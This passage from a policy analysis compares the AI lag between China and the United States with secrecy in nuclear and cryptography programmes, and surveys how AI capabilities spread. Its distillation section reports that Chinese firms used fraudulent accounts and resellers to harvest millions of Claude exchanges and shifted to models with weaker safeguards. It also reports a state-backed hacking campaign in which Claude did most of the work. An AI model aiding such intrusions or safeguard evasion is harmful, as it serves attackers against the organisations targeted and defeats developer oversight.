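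An estimate of the lag between Chinese and American models based on their scores on a single day can easily be off by several months. In mid-December 2025, the top Chinese score listed by Epoch AI was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April with 146.8, which makes the lag eight months. But the uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max's score was 139.8 to 153.2, and the upper end was above the score of OpenAI's newest model.

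Other estimates use slightly different comparisons. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight with closed models. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese with American models, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier is closed. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cyber skills, as do the results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which are reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both cyber and overall ability. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, gives a recent overall figure.

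| Source | Period | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, overall | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, overall | About 8 |
| Edwards and Emberson | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, overall | 4 on average, or 6 with a stricter matching rule |
| CAISI | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 overall, 4 on cyber |
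| The Decoder, citing AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 |
| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | Chinese and American models, overall | 6.5 |

Chinese models were 14 months behind American ones in May 2024, when one first overtook GPT-4. Estimates of the lag for 2026 range from four to eight months, but their methods differ too much to show a trend within the year. The research firm SemiAnalysis sees a cycle in which the gap between open and closed models widens when one laboratory makes an advance, then narrows as others work out what it did and catch up. It finds that with each new generation, open models have taken half as long to catch up as they did in the previous one.

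Reports that American and Chinese AI are nearly equal mostly rely on percentage gaps in performance. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 3 percent in October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. That estimate uses the LiveBench benchmark, on which DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4.

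A small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability, especially on an easy test. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one of CAISI's sets of school mathematics problems, but on a private test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that benchmarks may show which model is better without showing by how much. Measuring the lag in months avoids part of this problem, since it depends mainly on the order in which models reached a given level.

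How far behind a model appears still depends on the choice of tests. V4 looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but CAISI, which had committed to its own tests in advance, found a gap of eight months. Developers can also train on public tests, deliberately or by accident. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in November 2026 so that laboratories could not train on most of it. The best American model now scores 65 on that index and the best Chinese model 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

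### What the lag leaves out

All these figures describe the past. *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes them from a forecast of how long today's best closed model will stay ahead, which a government would rather have. Nobody can measure that lead until a rival catches up. Progress also comes in jumps as new models are released, so rankings can change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

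A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in ability, which would matter more to an intruder than the lag itself. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber skills. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks on recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 percent.

Benchmarks measure what a model can do, but its military value also depends on how many copies an army can run. 80,000 Hours puts American computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's. Even with equally good models, the United States could search far more networks for flaws or analyse far more satellite images at once. Public benchmarks also leave out the models companies keep private, and they seldom test battlefield conditions such as jammed radios and false data from an enemy.

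### Commercial models in military hands

The clearest early case of an army adapting a commercial model from a rival country came from China. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. They intended the resulting model, ChatBIT, for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them against people who already had the weights. Within days of the report, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

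ChatBIT was a modest project. The researchers trained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny amount for a language model, and did not say whether the army had put it into service. The paper shows that military researchers could obtain and adapt an American model, but not that this made the army stronger.

Chinese military researchers and suppliers have since turned to Chinese models. In October 2025, Reuters described procurement notices, patents and papers that mentioned DeepSeek. The state arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle that used DeepSeek's model and could carry out combat support autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Demonstrations and patents are weak evidence of what soldiers use, but they suggest that Chinese developers'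 commercial work reaches the arms industry quickly.

The Pentagon also buys AI from companies, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. AI adoption may be further along in intelligence work than in combat. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had targeted about 30 organisations and breached a few of them, with Claude doing most of the work. A hacking unit can adopt a coding model with little reorganisation, so adoption capacity theory would predict that such units adopt AI early.

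### Which premises have held

Horowitz was right that companies would lead AI research, and that its civilian and military uses would overlap. The overlap is strongest in hacking, analysis and planning. It remains largely unproven for weapons and battle management, because armies reveal little about how well their systems work.

Imitation has been fast, but it has involved far fewer countries than the worldwide competition he expected if military AI grew out of commercial AI. China is months behind the United States despite having a fraction of its compute, and no other country is close to either in building frontier models. Most states can get a capable model only because someone else offers access or publishes the weights. The fear that only the richest states would have enough compute has therefore come true for developing models, but much less so for using them.

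The lead in models is short, but the military lead may not be. Nobody has published a comparable measure of how quickly the American and Chinese armed forces turn a new model into a usable military capability. Under Horowitz's theory, a large difference between the two is most likely to appear in this speed, and Ding and Dafoe would expect the difference to take decades to show fully.

It is also unclear how much of China's speed comes from the technology's commercial origin and how much from access that others could close off. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that China's compute alone would put it about 13 months behind. It attributes the difference between that estimate and China's actual lag to distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in other countries,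 and that American developers have made their models harder to distil. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases, and the lag could grow to nine months. If it does, that would show that imitating a commercial technology depends partly on conditions that a government and its companies can change.

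## What secrecy achieved in earlier state programmes

Some governments have kept research far more secret than any AI company does today, and their record gives a rough idea of what a state could gain by closing AI research. The two best-documented cases are nuclear weapons and cryptography. Cryptography depends almost entirely on ideas, while nuclear weapons also require rare metals and enormous plants. Rivals eventually developed the same capabilities in both cases, but the delay varied widely, and secrecy was only one of the reasons for it.

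### The physicists' secret

Nuclear secrecy began with scientists, before any government asked for it. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split, or fission, released enough neutrons to cause further fissions, it could start a chain reaction and possibly make a bomb feasible. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. According to his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, he wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot on 2 February 1939 and proposed that British, French and American physicists discuss any such results privately instead of publishing them.

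Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), used letters and telegrams to reconstruct how close Szilard came to getting physicists to agree to delay publication. Under the plan, authors would still send papers to journals to prove who was first, but the journals would wait to print them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists supported the idea, and Niels Bohr went along with it. Enrico Fermi, whose first response had been "Nuts!", agreed to accept a majority vote.

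Joliot's team refused in early April. They doubted that a pact promoted by two refugees would hold, and they needed to be first to raise money for nuclear power. They also expected the manuscripts to leak. A news release had added to their reluctance by wrongly suggesting that a Washington laboratory had already announced their discovery. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and Weart thinks the paper may have prompted Soviet physicists to do the same.

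The second attempt worked better because France was falling to the German army and American physicists felt almost at war. In the spring of 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed that journals send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which would decide whether to hold them back. The physicists withheld two very valuable results. One was Fermi's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could be used to build a reactor. The other was a paper by Louis Turner of Princeton predicting the element later named plutonium, the easiest route to a bomb.

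German scientists measured carbon themselves, got the wrong result and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. The American figure could have corrected them if it had been published. But this error probably wasn't the only reason Germany failed to build a bomb. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb, cites an estimate that the whole German project employed about 1,000 people. He also says that its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, asked for a very small sum when the armaments minister offered money.

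### How the Soviet Union found out

Censorship also hinted at the work it was meant to hide. The young Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that British and American papers on fission had suddenly stopped appearing, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to warn him. His inference was sound, but Moscow had already received other warnings. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history, Soviet intelligence had heard of British and American talk of a bomb in September 1941. A British government report on how to build one reached Moscow the next month, but Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap, and the German army was approaching the city. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, after a separate report about German work.

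Flerov could draw a conclusion from the absence of papers only because physicists had published so much before. A field gives this signal when it goes from open to closed, as AI is now doing, but not if it has always been secret.

The most valuable Soviet source was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos. He explained that plutonium sometimes undergoes fission spontaneously, so the simple method of firing one piece into another would set it off too early. He also described the solution, implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides, and supplied a sketch of the bomb with its dimensions. Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, independently passed on details that confirmed this. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that the security forces tapped phones and read mail but did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos.

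Soviet secrecy then reduced the value of what the spies had stolen. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from, so he suggested promising lines of research and they repeated the work. Many of them believed for decades that the ideas had been their own.

The US government itself released a good deal of information about the bomb project. On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, it published the official history now known as the Smyth Report, while physicists were still waiting for permission to publish papers on plutonium. The report covered the basic physics, the organisation of the project and the methods that had produced plutonium and enriched uranium, but left out implosion. A foreign laboratory could learn from it which methods had worked, but not how to build the plants.

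The bombing of Hiroshima revealed more than the report did, because it proved that a bomb was possible. In May 1945, despite the stolen documents, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only about 400 more people for the main laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority and told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked.

### Where the four years went

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. The two designs were virtually the same. The US Army set up its bomb project in August 1942 and tested a weapon in just under three years without a blueprint, while the Soviet crash programme took four years even though it had one from the start. Most of the Soviet delay after 1945 must therefore have come from materials, industry and the damage of the war, not from a lack of design secrets.

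The Soviet project's worst problem was uranium. The Americans had ore from the Belgian Congo, but in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) traces the Soviet project back to a radium mine in Central Asia, but nobody had developed the region's uranium deposits on the necessary scale. A graphite reactor like the one Fermi built in Chicago in 1942 needed far more uranium than the wartime Soviet project could find. In 1945 a Soviet team discovered 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Large ore deposits were found in Soviet-occupied Germany in 1946. By 1951 the programme involved over 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining in Eastern Europe.

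Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project are fairly close. The Department of Energy history gives a minimum of 12 to 18 months. *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report of November 1950, quotes the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission as saying that Fuchs saved the Soviets one to two years. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's history, reports that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. Better secrecy would therefore have extended the American monopoly from four years to between five and seven. These are expert guesses, but there is good evidence that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without espionage. In 1941 two of them calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of the right kind of uranium. They started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a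 refugee physicist in Britain, had published openly.

The hydrogen bomb is a useful check because its essential secret seems to have held. The United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952. Fuchs had passed on an early American concept, but it did not work, and he was in prison when American physicists found one that did. Soviet physicists found an equivalent design themselves and tested it in November 1955. Holloway's best evidence is a letter to the Soviet leadership just before the test, in which Kurchatov and others could only infer from the size of American explosions that the Americans probably had the same idea.

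The United States led the Soviet Union by four years on the atomic bomb, whose design leaked, and by three years on the two-stage hydrogen bomb, whose design did not. A stolen design might have shortened the second lead, but the reactors, plants and trained staff that the Soviet Union had by the 1950s mattered more.

American officials had expected a longer monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the Senate that a Soviet bomb would probably take 15 to 20 years, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. He thought little of Soviet engineers and believed the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. Many scientists who had worked for him knew the leading Soviet physicists and thought them capable. American intelligence analysts had almost no evidence but made a better forecast, predicting in October 1946 that the Soviets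 would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to a CIA history. Groves was also wrong about the ore, since uranium turned out to be common once governments paid prospectors to look for it. Reactors and enrichment plants were a more lasting obstacle.

Nine states now have nuclear weapons, fewer than many people once feared. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a paper on US law, suggests that the secrecy rules of the Atomic Energy Act may have indirectly helped keep the number low. Any such effect is hard to separate from that of treaties, alliances and controls on nuclear material. The paper also acknowledges that the basic science was open before the Second World War and that making a weapon required infrastructure.

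### Ciphers need no uranium

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armies spent heavily to deliver keys safely. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in a secret report of January 1970 that sharing a secret key was unnecessary in principle, because the recipient could publish one key for encrypting messages and keep a different one for reading them.

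In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes only their product, n. Anyone can encrypt a message m as the remainder when mⁿ is divided by n. Someone who knows p and q can easily recover m, but as far as anyone knew, no one else could if the primes were large enough. A third colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key over a line that others can hear.

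GCHQ kept its work on public-key cryptography secret until December 1997. By then academics had long since discovered the same methods, and their versions were protecting payments on the internet.

| Idea | Found in secret | Published openly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting without a shared key, in principle | Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, November 1976 | Almost 7 years |
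| A working method based on primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

Differential cryptanalysis is a way of breaking ciphers. The attacker chooses pairs of messages that differ in a particular way, has them encrypted, and compares the results. Some differences between the encrypted versions occur more often than they would by chance, and the pattern reveals parts of the key. IBM's researchers knew the technique when they designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, and they built the cipher to resist it. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that IBM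 had kept its design criteria secret because, after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), it concluded that publishing them would reveal the technique and weaken the American advantage in cryptography.

This secret probably lasted so much longer than GCHQ's because so few people outside government were studying ciphers. Academic research in the field was tiny in 1974 and grew quickly only after Diffie and Hellman's paper. The secret was also more useful, since foreign designers who did not know of the attack could build ciphers that were vulnerable to it. Outsiders don't know how much the NSA gained from that, or when Soviet codebreakers found the technique. The gaps in the table therefore run to the first open publication and may overstate the lead over a rival state.

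By the 1990s the ideas behind strong encryption were public, and the US government was trying to restrict products. It classed strong encryption software as a munition and generally let companies export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, tried enough of them to break a message from Netscape's export browser, using roughly 120 workstations and a couple of larger machines for eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit version sold to Americans would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long. Foreign companies could also write strong encryption. In 1999 a George Washington University survey counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

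The export rules could require a licence for a program on a disk but not for the same code printed in a book, so volunteers in Europe scanned in the pages of Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP. A graduate student, Daniel Bernstein, challenged the licensing rules in court over his own cipher. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions. For several years the restrictions had kept encryption weak in ordinary software sold abroad, which presumably helped American eavesdroppers, but any state that wanted strong ciphers could get them.

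### What made control work

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2017 study for Harvard's Belfer Center, compared how the United States had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. Allen and Chan considered each technology's destructive potential, cost, complexity, civilian uses and difficulty of monitoring. They thought AI might be close to a worst case because it was potentially very destructive, possibly cheap, widely useful to civilians and hard to monitor.

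Their four cases can also show which conditions make it easier for a government to keep control. Three seem to matter most:

| Technology | Scarce materials or equipment? | Few producers? | Is government the main customer? | How control fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, plutonium, enriched uranium and the plants to make them | Yes | Yes | Nine nuclear-armed states after eight decades |
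| Aerospace | Yes for jet engines and stealth materials | Yes | For combat aircraft, not for airliners | Long leads in a few areas |
| Cyber | No | No | No | Tools and methods spread widely |
| Biotechnology | Rarely, apart from some dangerous pathogens | No | No | Mostly open science, and a weapons ban that the Soviet Union secretly broke |
| AI | Yes, advanced chips | Yes at the frontier, but in two rival countries | No | China trails by four to eight months |

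In aerospace, keeping an idea secret may matter little when the equipment is difficult to make. Lockheed's engineers designed the first stealth aircraft using equations from a book that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published openly in 1962. The American F-117 entered service in 1983, and China's first stealth fighter in 2017. The Soviet Union never fielded one, although it had the equations first. Stealth is an extreme case, as Horowitz acknowledged, but jet engines have been hard to copy for similar reasons.

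A few government agencies could control cryptography partly because armies and diplomats were almost the only customers for serious work in the field. The agencies could employ most of the experts and decide what to publish. They lost control within about a decade after banks and computer companies began to need encryption and academics took up the subject. Private customers and investors already pay for most AI research, so a government that closed it would have to replace their money or persuade them to accept less.

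Only a few companies build frontier AI models, which may make secrecy easier, but at least one rival state already has several such companies. Secrets are also hard to keep even within a small group, and leading AI companies employ thousands of people. In 1950 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission said that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and that the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs had known all about it.

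### Is compute AI's uranium?

Compute is the closest thing AI has to a scarce material. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90 percent of the compute behind frontier systems, and that the cost of keeping up with the leaders rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Advanced chips may be an even better barrier than uranium ore. Prospectors found more ore when governments paid them to look, but making advanced chips requires lithography machines, and the most advanced of these come from a single supplier.

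However, each new bomb needs more plutonium or enriched uranium, while a developer who has trained a model can copy its weights for almost nothing. A government that controls chips can slow a rival's training and limit how many copies the rival runs, but it can't make each copy as hard to produce as the first.

The compute needed for a given capability also falls as methods improve, whereas the minimum amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is fixed by physics. Suppose the compute requirement falls by a factor of g each year and a rival has 1/k of the leader's compute. If both use the same share of their compute for training, the rival can match what the leader trains today after ln k / ln g years. The United States has roughly 16 times as much compute as China, so if the requirement falls fourfold each year, the wait is two years. Doubling the gap to 32-fold adds only six months. The formula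 is too simple to be a forecast, and China's actual lag is much shorter, partly because its developers can learn from American models.

Secrecy and chip controls work better together, because better methods reduce a rival's need for chips only if the rival learns them. If secrecy halved the rival's yearly improvement in methods, from fourfold to twofold, a 16-fold gap in chips would delay it by four years instead of two. A laboratory that obtains a better training method needs fewer chips from then on, whereas Soviet engineers with a stolen bomb design still had to find uranium.

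How long such a method would stay secret is uncertain. Outsiders took three to seven years to rediscover GCHQ's methods, when only a handful of them were working on the problem. Thousands of AI researchers in several countries now work on much the same questions with similar tools, so rediscovery is likely to be faster. But when a rival is only four to eight months behind, even one extra year would more than double the lead.

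## How a capability reaches another state

A rival state can benefit from an AI model without repeating the research behind it. It can read papers, download weights, hire staff, steal files, train its own model on another model's answers, or use that model over the internet. If these fail, it can try to make the discovery itself. Publishing less closes only some of these routes, so its value to the state that does it depends on which ones the rival is using.

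| Route | What the rival gets | Does less publication narrow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Methods, which it must still make work | Yes |
| Open weights | The finished model | Yes, if developers also keep their weights |
| Staff who move | Methods and know-how | No, and demand for staff may rise |
| Theft | Documents, code or weights | No, and the incentive to steal may grow |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities | No |
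| Use of a hosted model | Answers and finished work, while access lasts | No |
| Independent discovery | Its own version | Partly, because researchers build on papers |

### Papers and weights

When a method is published, foreign laboratories can use it without repeating the experiments behind it. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find out how to divide compute between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. They concluded that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. To check this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

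Leading companies now withhold much of this kind of work, so an order to stop publishing would deprive a rival state of less than it would have in 2022. The order would mainly affect universities and papers that companies consider harmless.

When a developer releases a model's weights, a rival state can download and adapt the model, as Chinese military researchers did with Meta's Llama. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models of 2026 trail the best closed ones by four months, or 8 points on its index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A state with no AI industry can therefore get within about one product update of the frontier by paying only for hardware. A developer can keep its own weights private, but the rival can still download the next best open model, possibly from a country with different rules.

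### Staff who move

Hiring researchers gives a rival the know-how that papers leave out. In early 2025, ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google, to lead its basic AI research. By the end of that year, Tencent had made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. Such moves are legal and need not involve secrets, so their effect is almost impossible to measure.

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University traced the careers of more than 200 researchers who had signed DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China. American training probably helped DeepSeek, but the company did not depend on it for most of its staff.

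The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen steeply. As a result, fewer people will be able to take American methods home, but more will work for other countries from the start.

Publishing less doesn't stop people from leaving, and it makes those who know the unpublished methods more valuable to a competitor. Moves between American companies also make it easier for these methods to reach another state. When a researcher goes from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, a foreign recruiter or spy can look for the methods that researcher knows at both companies.

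### Theft of methods and weights

The best-documented theft from an AI company was the work of one employee. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports the prosecution's account that Ding copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year. The files covered the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large models.

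Several months after the copying began, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. He circulated a document that cited experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He also applied to a Chinese government programme for attracting technical talent. While he was in China, an intern used his Google badge so that he would appear to be at the office.

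In August, the trial judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The trade secret convictions stood, and Ding was sentenced to a year in prison less one day, with nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

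The convictions establish that the files left Google, but not that any Chinese developer used them to train a better model. Historians can trace how Soviet physicists used Klaus Fuchs's reports, but no comparable record exists for the Google files. Still, if an unskilled thief could take 500 files over a year, a trained one backed by an intelligence service could presumably take more.

Model weights are harder to steal than documents because they are much larger. Copying Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes would take about six hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines storing the weights to ten megabits per second, the copy would take 26 days, and someone might notice. A description of a training method fits on a few pages or in an employee's memory, so limiting traffic will not protect it.

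*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security by the attacker each should be able to stop:

| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

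Nevo and colleagues describe the fifth level as about 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach that level and that doing so would probably require help from government security agencies. Ding, an insider, belongs at level 3.

When a company stops publishing, rivals who used to read its papers have a reason to break into its computers, which are no more secure than before. Secrecy helps against theft if the company also restricts what its own staff can see, but researchers who cannot read each other's work repeat it.

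### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the "teacher", and trains a weaker "student" model on the answers. The training adjusts the student's weights until the student gives a high probability to the teacher's words. Answers that include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning are especially valuable, because the student can learn how to reach a solution as well as the solution itself. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies distilling a competitor's model without permission.

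In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Just Security notes that OpenAI and Google described similar attempts on their models the same month.

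The numbers had grown a good deal by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave these totals:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
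| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

If each of Alibaba's exchanges yielded 5,000 tokens, a figure made up for illustration, the company would have collected about 755 billion tokens. That is a few percent of the tens of trillions that a large model learns from in its first stage of training, but it would be a lot for the later stages, in which a model learns to reason and use tools.

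Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large pools of accounts. Some used other people's questions instead of asking their own. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, showed them Claude's answers, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

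China's government calls the charges "unfounded accusations" and says the technique is common throughout the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. American developers sometimes learn from Chinese models too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions a report that the American company Thinking Machines generated early training data for its model Inkling using Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose weights, unlike Claude's, are public.

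#### How much distillation explains

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI think distillation explains most of China's progress in AI. Their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

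Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that a stronger model's outputs are an efficient way to start a model on reasoning. But he thinks they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that losing access to them would not slow that progress much.

The timing of China's gains only partly supports the agencies' account. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Washington think tank SCSP, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. It then widened to about 9 by November 2025, during a year in which the agencies say Chinese companies were distilling heavily. It might have widened further without distillation. SCSP warns that benchmark results cannot separate gains from copying and gains from Chinese engineering.

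80,000 Hours estimates that compute alone would put China about 13 months behind instead of 6.5, which suggests a larger effect. But the difference may also reflect other things that helped close the gap, including published papers, returning researchers and good ideas. Distillation probably saves Chinese developers some months, mostly on reasoning and agentic work, but they still have to build a base model good enough to learn from the answers.

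Anthropic reports that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and study new model designs. This use may matter as much as the harvested answers, because it speeds up Alibaba's own research and would not show up in a comparison of the two companies' models.

The military value of a distilled model depends on which abilities survive distillation. Anthropic's experiments indicate that general reasoning transfers and brings some dangerous skills with it, even when the training exchanges barely cover those skills. They also indicate that the teacher model's safeguards do not transfer. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes Chinese papers on distilling reasoning from frontier models, many by researchers with ties to the army or the arms industry. The resulting models are in use or proposed for surveillance, military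 and cyber work. However, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time. A company that relies on another company's model outputs does need new ones whenever frontier models improve.

#### Narrowing it

Distillation requires no published research, so a company that stopped publishing papers would still be fully exposed to it. The company can limit this exposure by controlling who uses the model and how much of its reasoning they see. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google stopped showing users the full reasoning of its Gemini models because it feared distillation.

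Anthropic announced on 12 October that new safeguards had cut the reasoning data that distillers extract by 90 to 99 percent, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the evidence comes from internal evaluations and that Anthropic does not know how long the safeguards will hold. Anthropic says it has given up several trillion tokens of paid traffic because of the safeguards, and it now charges for some blocked requests, including those of honest customers.

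Strong safeguards on one model can also push distillers towards less protected ones. Z.ai first tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable, which has strong protections in that area. It gave up and turned to an older Claude model and to the leading model of another American company, which its employees judged to have weaker safeguards. How easily capabilities spread this way therefore depends largely on the least careful leading developer. It is even harder to stop distillers from using purchased transcripts, since the people who held the conversations may have been ordinary customers.

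### Working through a hosted model

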